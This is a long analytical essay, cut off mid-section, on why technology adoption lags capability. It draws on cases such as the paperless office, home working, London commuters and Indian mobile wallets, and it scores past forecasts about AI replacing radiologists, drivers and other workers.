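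A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop production work to redesign the process around a new technology, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But if the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm has produced 90 units of goods and 10 units' worth of a better process. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the increase is the return on an investment that nobody counted. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like the letter J.

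Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used stock market values to estimate the missing investment. If investors value companies with a lot of computer equipment at far more than the equipment cost, the difference may reflect the training and new procedures that go with the equipment. After adjusting for such assets related to computer hardware and software, they found that the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures.

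That estimate depends on investors having paid for reorganisation, but a company with many computers may also have a high share price because it faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, used a different approach and found an error in the opposite direction. He compared industries' measured productivity growth with their prices and with the growth in demand for their products, and concluded that official figures *overstate* productivity growth in industries that use computers, by about 0.3 percentage points for every percentage point of spending that goes on computer and electronic inputs. The J-curve allows for overstatement in its later stage, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the size and even the direction of the current error are uncertain.

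The theory is also hard to test while a substitution is under way. Productivity figures can be disappointing because firms are at the bottom of a J-curve or because the technology doesn't help much. Distinguishing the two requires evidence that firms are reorganising, and even that wouldn't show when the investment will raise productivity.

The best recent evidence comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), in which Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, used Census Bureau data on individual factories for 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers that adopted AI. Productivity and profits fell at first, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses, as one would expect if they had more established routines and equipment to change. Surviving manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this result leaves out the firms that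 failed, so it overstates the later gains for adopters as a whole. The data also end in 2021, before chatbots came into common use at work.

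## Habits and shared routines: what observation and sudden disruptions show

The older factories that struggled most with AI had established routines as well as old equipment, and routines are much harder to measure. An office may keep printing its documents because its staff are used to paper, paper suits the work, a new system costs too much, or its clients still want printed copies. Sales figures for paper don't show which of these reasons applies, and low use of an AI tool similarly doesn't show why staff ignore it.

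The reasons people delay switching matter to a forecaster because they imply different timing. A cost barrier shrinks as prices fall, but a habit may last until the people who have it retire. If everyone is waiting for others to switch, nothing may happen for decades, and then most people may switch within months.

When an event forces people to switch for a while, what they do once they are free to go back can help to tell these reasons apart.

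| Why people had not switched | What to expect when the old way becomes available again |
|---|---|
| The old way was better or cheaper | They go back |
| Private habit: they knew of a better way but kept to the old one | After a short interruption most go back, and after a long one they may have a new habit |
| Lack of experimentation: they had never tried the new way | People it suits keep it, and the rest go back |
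| Coordination: switching paid only if others switched too | They keep it if enough others switched, and more people may join |

### Paper in the office

In June 1975, BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* collected predictions from equipment makers and consultants. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, expected that in 1995 he would call up his files and mail on a screen with a keyboard at his desk. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little thought businesses' use of paper for records and correspondence should be declining by 1980.

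Pake described the office of 1995 very well, but Giuliano was about twenty years too early. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Nondurable Goods* estimates that the office-type paper Americans discard, including what they recycle, rose from 4.0 million tons in 1980 to 7.4 million in 2000, then fell to 6.6 million in 2005 and 4.0 million in 2018. These figures include paper from homes and schools and leave out paper still in filing cabinets, so they date the peak only roughly. The decline has continued since. The trade association AF&PA reported that American shipments of printing and writing paper, a wider category, fell by 8 per cent in 2025.

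At first, the new machines gave people more to print. Sellen and Harper report in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* that organisations used 40 per cent more paper on average after they introduced e-mail.

Some people in the industry had expected office workers to resist. William Laughlin, a vice-president of IBM, said, "People will adapt nicely to office systems—if their arms are broken." Evelyn Berezin, whose company sold text-editing typewriters, told BusinessWeek that changing the way people are used to working always takes longer than expected.

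Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper, who worked at a Xerox laboratory, doubted that habit was the whole explanation and went to watch people at work. For Sellen and Harper (1997), in *Paper as an Analytic Resource for the Design of New Technologies*, the test case was the International Monetary Fund in Washington, which had about 3,000 staff on networked computers. The fieldwork took six months and included interviews with 138 people, 25 of whom also kept a log of their activities for five days in 1995. (Sellen and Harper acknowledged that paper was a major source of revenue for Xerox.)

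The most detailed figures come from only eight economists, who spent 71 per cent of their writing time editing and reviewing rather than drafting. When they revised their own sections on screen, they also used paper 89 per cent of the time. They always marked up other people's documents on paper. When they met to revise a document together, they worked from paper alone 82 per cent of the time.

The economists used paper because it had advantages over the screens of 1995, not out of habit. Several of them wrote each report, so they had to compare its sections with one another and with earlier reports, and screens were too small to show many pages at once. Handwritten comments stood out from the text and showed who had made them. In a meeting, people could see which page a colleague was looking at.

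Hand delivery looks more like custom, though it had practical uses. Staff often carried important reports to the department that reviewed them, and one deputy chief called this "too important to leave to email". It gave the two departments a chance to talk, and a report on the reviewer's desk was hard to overlook.

Larger screens, tablets and software that tracks changes later removed many of paper's advantages, and paper use fell as they spread. In *The paperless office twenty years later*, Briscoe (2022) found that paper consumption had levelled off worldwide and was falling in most regions. He credited both better devices and the time people needed to change their behaviour. In The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office* (2005), a paper-industry consultant attributed the decline to people growing comfortable with keeping documents only in electronic form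 and to employers hiring fewer office workers. These causes reduced paper use at about the same time, so the totals can't show how much each contributed.

Sellen and Harper showed that paper had real advantages in 1995. But nobody took the economists' paper away, so we can't know how well they would have managed without it. Knowing what paper was good for didn't help Sellen and Harper predict the timing either. At the start of this century, when American paper use was about to fall, they predicted in their book that offices would need paper for many years to come. Sellen had changed her mind about the paperless office by 2014, according to CMSWire, but still wouldn't predict a date.

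### Working from home

The American engineer Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973. In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler imagined homes becoming "electronic cottages" and considered what would happen if 10 to 20 per cent of the workforce shifted to working at home over the next 20 to 30 years. The Economist was more cautious in *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (1978). It accepted that office staff could in theory work from home, but expected the necessary systems to arrive slowly, partly because different machines couldn't yet communicate with one another.

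Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) estimate in *The Evolution of Work from Home* that Americans worked 0.4 per cent of paid workdays at home in 1965 and 7.2 per cent in 2019. The share jumped to 61.5 per cent in May 2020, when COVID-19 closed workplaces, and had fallen to 28 per cent by June 2023. By 2025 it had settled at about 25 per cent. If Toffler's scenario counts as a forecast that a tenth of work would move home by about 2005, he was 15 years too early, and the shift was caused by a pandemic he could not have foreseen.

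The lack of complementary technologies explains much of that delay. None of the main video-meeting, file-sharing and collaboration services that people relied on in 2020 existed in 2000. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from zero in 2000 to more than 70 per cent in 2018.

By the late 2010s, however, people could have worked from home far more than they did. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37 per cent of American workers had jobs they could do entirely from home. Employers also differed widely in how much remote work they allowed for similar jobs. In 2022, 45 per cent of Honda's advertisements for engineers in the United States offered some remote work, compared with 23 per cent at General Motors, 8 per cent at Ford and none at Tesla. In 2019, the share had been close to zero at all four.

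When workplaces reopened, about two-thirds of the rise in home working disappeared. This suggests that offices did have advantages for a lot of the work, or at least that employers thought so. It is harder to explain why the remaining third hadn't happened before, if it suited employers and workers so well.

### Why some home working lasted

Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, used a monthly survey that had collected more than 30,000 responses. They argued that the pandemic had overcome three barriers to working from home: the cost of experimenting, overly pessimistic expectations, and the difficulty of coordinating a change with customers and suppliers. On average, working from home went better than people had expected.

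During the pandemic, workers also spent an average of 15 hours and $561 on setting up to work from home. Two-thirds said people they knew had come to think better of home working, and fewer than 7 per cent said the opposite. Inventors filed more patents for technologies that support home working.

In a revised version of the study, Barrero and colleagues estimate that forced experimentation can account for more than 90 per cent of the lasting rise in working from home since 2019, and that returning to earlier arrangements would lower output per hour by 3.5 per cent, with commuting time included in the hours. These figures come from an economic model that relies heavily on workers' self-reports, and workers may overrate their productivity at home because they like being there. In the 2021 survey, they were willing on average to give up 7 per cent of their pay for the option to work from home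 two or three days a week.

Even if the 90 per cent estimate is right, it applies only to the rise after 2019, not to the decades of delay before it. A clerk in 1985 could not have had a broadband connection, however much firms experimented. The estimate also doesn't clearly separate learning from coordination, because everyone experimented at once. A firm that tried home working on its own in 2015 would have learned how it worked while customers and suppliers were still in their offices, which is less useful than what firms learned in 2020.

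Barrero and colleagues cite a survey of 27 countries that also supports the view that the forced experience mattered. After the pandemic's first year, home working was more common in places that had had longer and stricter lockdowns. People there had more time to learn, but also more time to buy equipment and form new habits.

Some employers may have had a sensible reason not to offer home working before the pandemic. Barrero and colleagues describe a study of an American call-centre company where home working raised productivity by 8 per cent, but home jobs tended to attract less productive workers. A company may therefore hesitate to offer home working when its rivals don't, even if its existing staff work better at home. This problem shrinks once most employers offer home working.

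The survey was also useful for forecasting. In spring 2021, when Americans still did about 45 per cent of their work at home, Barrero and colleagues used employers' plans to predict that the share would settle at around 20 per cent. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020) reached the same figure with a model fitted to a separate survey. The actual share was about 25 per cent. Employers had just had a year of home working, an experience nobody had in Toffler's day.

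### Two trials at a Chinese travel company

Randomised trials can test the effects of home working without relying on people's opinions of their own work. Nicholas Bloom, James Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Does Working from Home Work?*, reported a trial at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency that Liang had co-founded. Of the call-centre staff who volunteered to work from home, 249 were eligible. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked at home four days a week for nine months, and the others stayed in the office as a comparison.

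Home workers' performance rose by 13 per cent. Nearly a third of the gain came from handling more calls per minute, and most of the rest from taking fewer breaks and sick days. They were also half as likely to resign. After the trial, Ctrip let its staff choose again, and more than half of those in the experiment changed their minds about where to work. The gain from home working then rose to 22 per cent, because people knew better what suited them. Since all of them had volunteered to work from home, this is good evidence that people can misjudge an arrangement they haven't tried.

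Bloom, Ruobing Han and Liang (2024) ran a second trial at the same company, by then called Trip.com, and described it in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. This time the 1,612 participants included engineers and staff in marketing and finance. Half of them could work from home two days a week for six months. Resignations fell by a third, and there was no detectable effect on performance reviews or promotions over the next two years. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6 per cent on average, but afterwards they thought it increased productivity by 1 per cent.

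The trials show that home working could be profitable and that managers had been too pessimistic, but both took place at one company with an unusually interested co-founder. The results of the first were public years before the pandemic, yet few employers acted on them. Many may have doubted that results from a Chinese call centre would apply to their own offices. Published evidence seems to have persuaded employers less than trying home working themselves.

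### A strike on the London Underground

The pandemic changed equipment, beliefs and other people's behaviour at once. The February 2014 London Underground strike isolates one barrier much better, because commuters could try a new route without buying anything or persuading anyone else to change.

The strike closed some stations for two days and left others open. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow regular commuters before, during and after it. They compared commuters whom the strike had forced off their usual route with those who could travel normally, to control for changes that affected all commuters.

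About one in 20 of the commuters forced to change kept their new route after the strike. Their old route was available again, so they presumably preferred the new one. The two-day strike was too short for them to form much of a habit. The effect was also stronger where the Underground map, which is not drawn to scale, distorts distances most. Both facts suggest that these commuters had not known about the better route.

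Larcom and colleagues argued that the effort of searching was too small to explain why people hadn't looked. Suppose that trying another route costs a commuter 10 minutes once, with a one-in-20 chance of finding a route that saves 4 minutes a day. Over 230 working days, the expected saving is

0.05 × 4 × 230 = 46 minutes

Trying another route is worthwhile, but 19 out of 20 people who try one will waste 10 minutes, so people with a tolerable route understandably don't bother.

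The other 19 in 20 commuters went back to their usual routes. Many were probably already using the best one, although some may have found a slightly better route and returned to the old one out of habit. The study is therefore strong evidence that a few commuters had experimented too little, but it provides little evidence about how common private habit is.

### India's withdrawn banknotes

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the existing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86 per cent of the country's currency by value, and printing replacements took months. Many shops began accepting payment through mobile wallets, which are phone apps that hold money. A shopkeeper needed little more than a phone to accept these payments, so equipment cost was not a large barrier.

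A mobile wallet is useful only if other people use it too. Suppose that accepting it costs a shopkeeper the equivalent of 30 rupees a month in trouble and brings in 1 rupee a month for each per cent of customers who use it. Accepting it is then worthwhile only if more than 30 per cent of customers use it. Suppose also that customers use the wallet only if more than 30 per cent of shops accept it. If both shares start at 10 per cent, neither shopkeepers nor customers have a reason to join. A cash shortage that temporarily raises both shares to 20 per cent will have no lasting effect, but one that raises them to 40 per cent will start growth that continues after the shortage ends.

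Nicolas Crouzet, Apoorv Gupta and Filippo Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, looked for this pattern in data from India's largest wallet provider. They compared districts where the cash shortage was more and less severe. The central bank distributed new notes through particular banks, so districts where those banks held a smaller share of deposits tended to have worse shortages. Retailers in the harder-hit districts adopted the wallet in greater numbers, and more kept joining after the shortage ended. The lasting effect was larger where the wallet was already better established.

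Crouzet and colleagues estimated that adoption would have risen about 45 per cent less if each retailer's benefit had not depended on how many others used the wallet. This is the best evidence of a coordination barrier among these cases. Retailers kept joining months after the shortage ended, and they would have had no reason to join so late if they had merely learned from the shortage that wallets worked. But retailers can also learn by watching their neighbours, which would produce some of the same late growth, so the exact percentage depends on the model.

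The wallet spread without displacing cash. Within two years, the value of notes in circulation was higher than before the withdrawal. American banks faced a similar coordination problem when they tried to replace cheques, but no government withdrew them.

### When would the barriers have fallen anyway?

A shock can show that a barrier existed, but not how long the barrier would have lasted without it. For example, a logistic curve drawn through home working's share of American workdays in 1965 and 2019 reaches 25 per cent in about 2046, while a straight line through the same two points doesn't reach it until about 2160. Neither projection allows for the possibility that a few large employers might have tried home working in the 2020s and found that it suited them, and that others might then have followed quickly.

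In India the delay might have been much shorter. A few months before the government withdrew the notes, the banks had launched UPI, a shared system that lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. It now handles billions of payments a month. Since a shared system removes much of the coordination problem, electronic payments would probably have spread within a few years even without the withdrawal. London's commuters had no such change coming, and some might have kept using the slower route until they changed jobs.

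## Forecasts that AI would replace workers, scored by date

Few forecasters who said AI would replace workers tried to predict when barriers like these would fall. Most predicted when a machine would be able to do the work and assumed that job losses would follow, so the two claims need separate scores.

### Simon and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to an essay of 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

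No machine can yet do all of that work. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot that could help an elderly person get into bed, wash or use the toilet. Simon's capability forecast is therefore at least 41 years too early, even counting from the later deadline.

In his 1960 essay, quoted in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade but thought that replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further off. The order looks right in 2026, but a decade was far too short. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 30 years after Simon's deadline.

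Simon did not predict that people would run out of work. He thought employers would use computers where their advantage over people was greatest. In his example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, so employers need fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers for every thousand staff. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that American unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technological change, and argued that economic institutions, not technology, determined how many people had work.

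More Americans had jobs in 1985 than ever before, so Simon was right about employment. He deserves only limited credit, because the machines needed to test his argument didn't exist.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, which became the most repeated figure on the subject. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could do these jobs "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take. Newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

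In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. An algorithm then compared these with 632 others on nine characteristics, such as how much originality or manual dexterity the work required, and gave each occupation a probability of automation. Occupations above 70 per cent counted as high-risk, and they employed 47 per cent of US workers. That figure therefore measures the share of workers in occupations that resemble the ones experts thought a machine could do.

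The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) instead used workers' own reports of their tasks, and estimated in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

If "a decade or two" counts as a deadline, the capability forecast remains open until 2033. There is no employment forecast to score, but we can compare how high-risk and low-risk jobs fared. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), an OECD study, used a related measure of risk in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones. The ratings were of some use in predicting which jobs would grow more slowly, but high-risk jobs as a group didn't shrink.

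In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability that physicians' jobs could be automated at 0.4 per cent, among the lowest on their list. Three years later, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals would soon not need any new radiologists.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes the prediction. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, in which a program learns from many examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

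Hinton's dates for machines outperforming radiologists were therefore 2021 and 2026. He gave no date for the loss of jobs, but his advice implied one. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so a doctor who began in 2016 would have qualified around the earlier date.

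AI outperformed radiologists on some scans four years before the first date Hinton forecast. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa recounts that CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But pneumonia is only one of many things a radiologist looks for. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, also reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when another hospital uses them.

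Breast screening provides stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that routine or to screening in which AI rated each scan's risk, sent most scans to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. It also reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

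A radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so the trial shows how well radiologists work with AI but not whether AI alone would beat them. Hinton's forecast of what AI could do was right for some scans, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was right for all the kinds that radiologists read. Chicago Booth Review concludes that he was not wrong about the technology, and notes that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That conclusion is generous, because the FDA clears a product for a particular use, which may be as modest as sharpening a blurry image.

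The employment forecast was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Hospitals also ignored the advice about training. They offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before.

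In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. His forecast of what AI could do was limited to image analysis, but he had also told people to stop training radiologists, which was advice about jobs.

(Another shortage in the news is sometimes confused with this one. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton made no forecast about them.)

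### Why hospitals still need radiologists

One reason is that reading scans takes up only 36 per cent of radiologists' time, according to Slashdot's summary. They also advise other doctors, teach and talk to patients, and some carry out procedures.

Demand has also grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

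A simple calculation shows how these two facts can cancel out a large saving. Suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists and AI halves the time they spend reading. The same work now takes 82 radiologists. If all their work then grows by 25 per cent, the group needs

82 × 1.25 = 102.5 radiologists

which is slightly more than before. If AI did *all* the reading, the group would need 64 × 1.25, or 80. That would be a loss of a fifth of the jobs, even though the machine had taken over the task the profession is known for.

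Radiologists vary widely around this average, though. Jeff Chang, who co-founded a company that makes AI for radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. A radiologist with that job has little other work to expand into.

AI programs that detect abnormalities can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which detections are real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Only about half of American radiologists use AI.

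The remaining obstacles are legal. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI system working alone missed a cancer.

Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main barrier. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, saying that AI could now replace "a great deal of radiologists". The article disputes this and argues that replacing them would shift the risk to patients. If Katz is right, a change in the payment rules could quickly eliminate jobs after ten years of little apparent change.

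Payment rules can't fully explain the shortage of radiologists, because Britain has a different payment system and a similar shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29 per cent shortfall of consultants there in 2024. But Britain also requires qualified people to take responsibility for reading scans, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without that requirement.

### Driverless cars

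Radiologists kept their jobs although AI became good at part of their work. Drivers kept theirs partly because the technology itself was late.

In December 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla's cars would be completely autonomous in about two years. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel, in large-scale taxi service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of the taxi app Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a collection of 20 such predictions by executives. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

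A limited service did begin in those years. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, let the public ride with no one at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, started a regular service in San Francisco, but GM suspended it in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian another vehicle had just hit. Ford closed its self-driving unit in 2022. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail a Waymo.

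Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had roughly 1,800 cars in five American cities in August 2025. It gave about 15 million rides that year, whereas Uber handled more than 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024. In mid-2026 Brooks expected Waymo to meet its target of ten American cities by the end of the year, although the company had cut back on freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Zoox, Amazon's rival service, was much smaller. Tesla's taxis still had a human driver inside or following in another car.

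| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: complete autonomy for Tesla's cars | 2017 | Tesla's taxis still had human drivers in mid-2026 | at least +9 |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not by 2026 | at least +5 |

Ford's promise is harder to score. Ford never launched its service, so the forecast was wrong about the company, but Waymo's fleet might count as large-scale by 2025. If so, a large-scale service arrived four years later than Ford promised.

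The score for a driverless-car forecast also depends on how much help the car may have. When a Waymo can't work out what to do, it can ask a person in a control centre for advice. Brooks reports that observers believe such requests come every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger has left open.

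An ordinary taxi firm doesn't pay for this support, because its drivers can shut the car doors themselves. Removing the driver therefore doesn't remove all the labour, and the saving depends on how many cars each remote worker can supervise.

The number of American heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2.1 million in 2024. Driverless trucks did not affect these figures, because Aurora, the first company to run them commercially on American highways, began only in 2025. It soon put an observer back in the cab. Taxi employment is harder to measure, since many drivers are self-employed. The data firm YipitData estimated that by mid-2025 Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in its San Francisco service area. Drivers there could lose work long before the national figures change, just as telephone operators in Lawrence lost their jobs 14 years before those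 in Lowell.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He expected most developments to take far longer than the executives did, and he has been right about most of the dates that have passed. For instance, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong.

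But Brooks made most of his predictions in the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a forecast can fail only if the event comes sooner. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, so he counts the prediction as correct, though he admits it was probably "wildly optimistic". His record shows that the executives were too hopeful, but it can't show how accurate his own dates were.

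His most doubtful score is for driverless taxis that can pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area of a major city. He predicted that this would not happen before 2032, but by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because the service uses remote staff and its cars are more selective than a human driver about where they stop. Yet he now accepts services with remote staff for his fifty-city prediction. If he accepted them in San Francisco too, the limited stopping places would be his only reason not to record an error of about minus eight years.

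Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, fit those dates, though he says he had no idea what it would be. None of his predictions was about employment.

### Amodei's open forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Neither has happened yet, but the forecast will not be late until after May 2030.

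The unemployment figure will be easy to check, but the claim about entry-level jobs won't be. Official statistics have no entry-level category, and Amodei didn't say whether he meant half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would otherwise exist in 2030. He also said "could", so he can reasonably deny having made a firm prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

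Amodei's forecast also needs a separate score for capability. If AI can do most entry-level office work by 2030 but employers still hire graduates, he will have been right about the technology but wrong about its effect on jobs, as Hinton partly was.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Unlike forecasts about cars, recent forecasts of what AI could do have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

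| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
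| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most other people, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which makes the error about minus 28 years. Forecasts about school-level competitions were also too late. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* reports that in 2022 experts expected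 AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what a small gain on a hard test meant. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent doubles the score, and another advance of the same size might take it from 10 to 20 per cent. A forecast that adds two points each time will be far too low, for the same reason as a straight line drawn through the start of an S-curve.

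Forecasts for a fixed date, such as those of test scores, are good evidence that people expected too little. Errors measured in years are less representative because of censoring. As of 2026, a forecast of 2054 may already have proved too late, but a forecast of 2030 cannot yet have proved too early.

Todd's collection also includes something about jobs. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they were right.

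### Too slow on capability and too fast on jobs?

Together, these results might suggest that people generally underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will take jobs.

| Forecaster | Capability | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Too fast | Right |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Open until about 2033 | No forecast |
| Hinton, 2016 | Right for some scans, unproven for others | Too fast |
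| Car and technology executives, 2015–2017 | Too fast | Mostly implied, and too fast |
| Most forecasters scored by Todd, 2025 | Too slow | Right so far |
| Amodei, 2025 | Implied, and open until 2030 | Open until 2030 |

None of these forecasters predicted both that AI capabilities would arrive too late and that AI would replace workers too early. The rule appears only when someone attributes the capability forecasts of Todd's panels and the job forecasts of people like Hinton to the same "we". Amara's law may combine two groups in the same way.

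The type of work matters too. The forecasts that gave too late a date were about mathematics and software, where a program can practise on problems with checkable answers and works entirely on a computer. The forecasts about cars and robots gave dates that were too early. A rule based on recent test scores would therefore be a poor guide to when machines will drive trucks or care for the elderly.

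The results support the narrower conclusion that employment didn't fall promptly when a machine became able to do part of a job. But the evidence for this comes mainly from radiology, because driverless cars arrived too recently and in too few places to test it. Radiology is also an unusual occupation, because the law requires a physician's signature and an ageing population is increasing demand, and neither is true of many office jobs.

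Hardly any forecasts about jobs have been scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled only five by September 2026 and judged one of them correct. Hinton's was the only one of the five about a particular occupation. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so their success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

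The closest thing to a larger test is a 2022 article by Michael Handel in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*. Handel examined employment in occupations that other writers had considered at risk from automation and found no general acceleration in job losses. But the article came out before ChatGPT, and many of the warnings he examined had no date. A test like his also couldn't identify forecasts that predicted job losses too late, because those errors will appear only if employment falls sooner than people expected.

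## What AI use and employment data show by late 2026

Overall US employment has not fallen so far, although AI has spread quickly. How quickly depends on the measure, and news reports often mix up how many people use AI, how many firms use it, how many hours of work it affects, and how many jobs are cut or left unfilled because of it.

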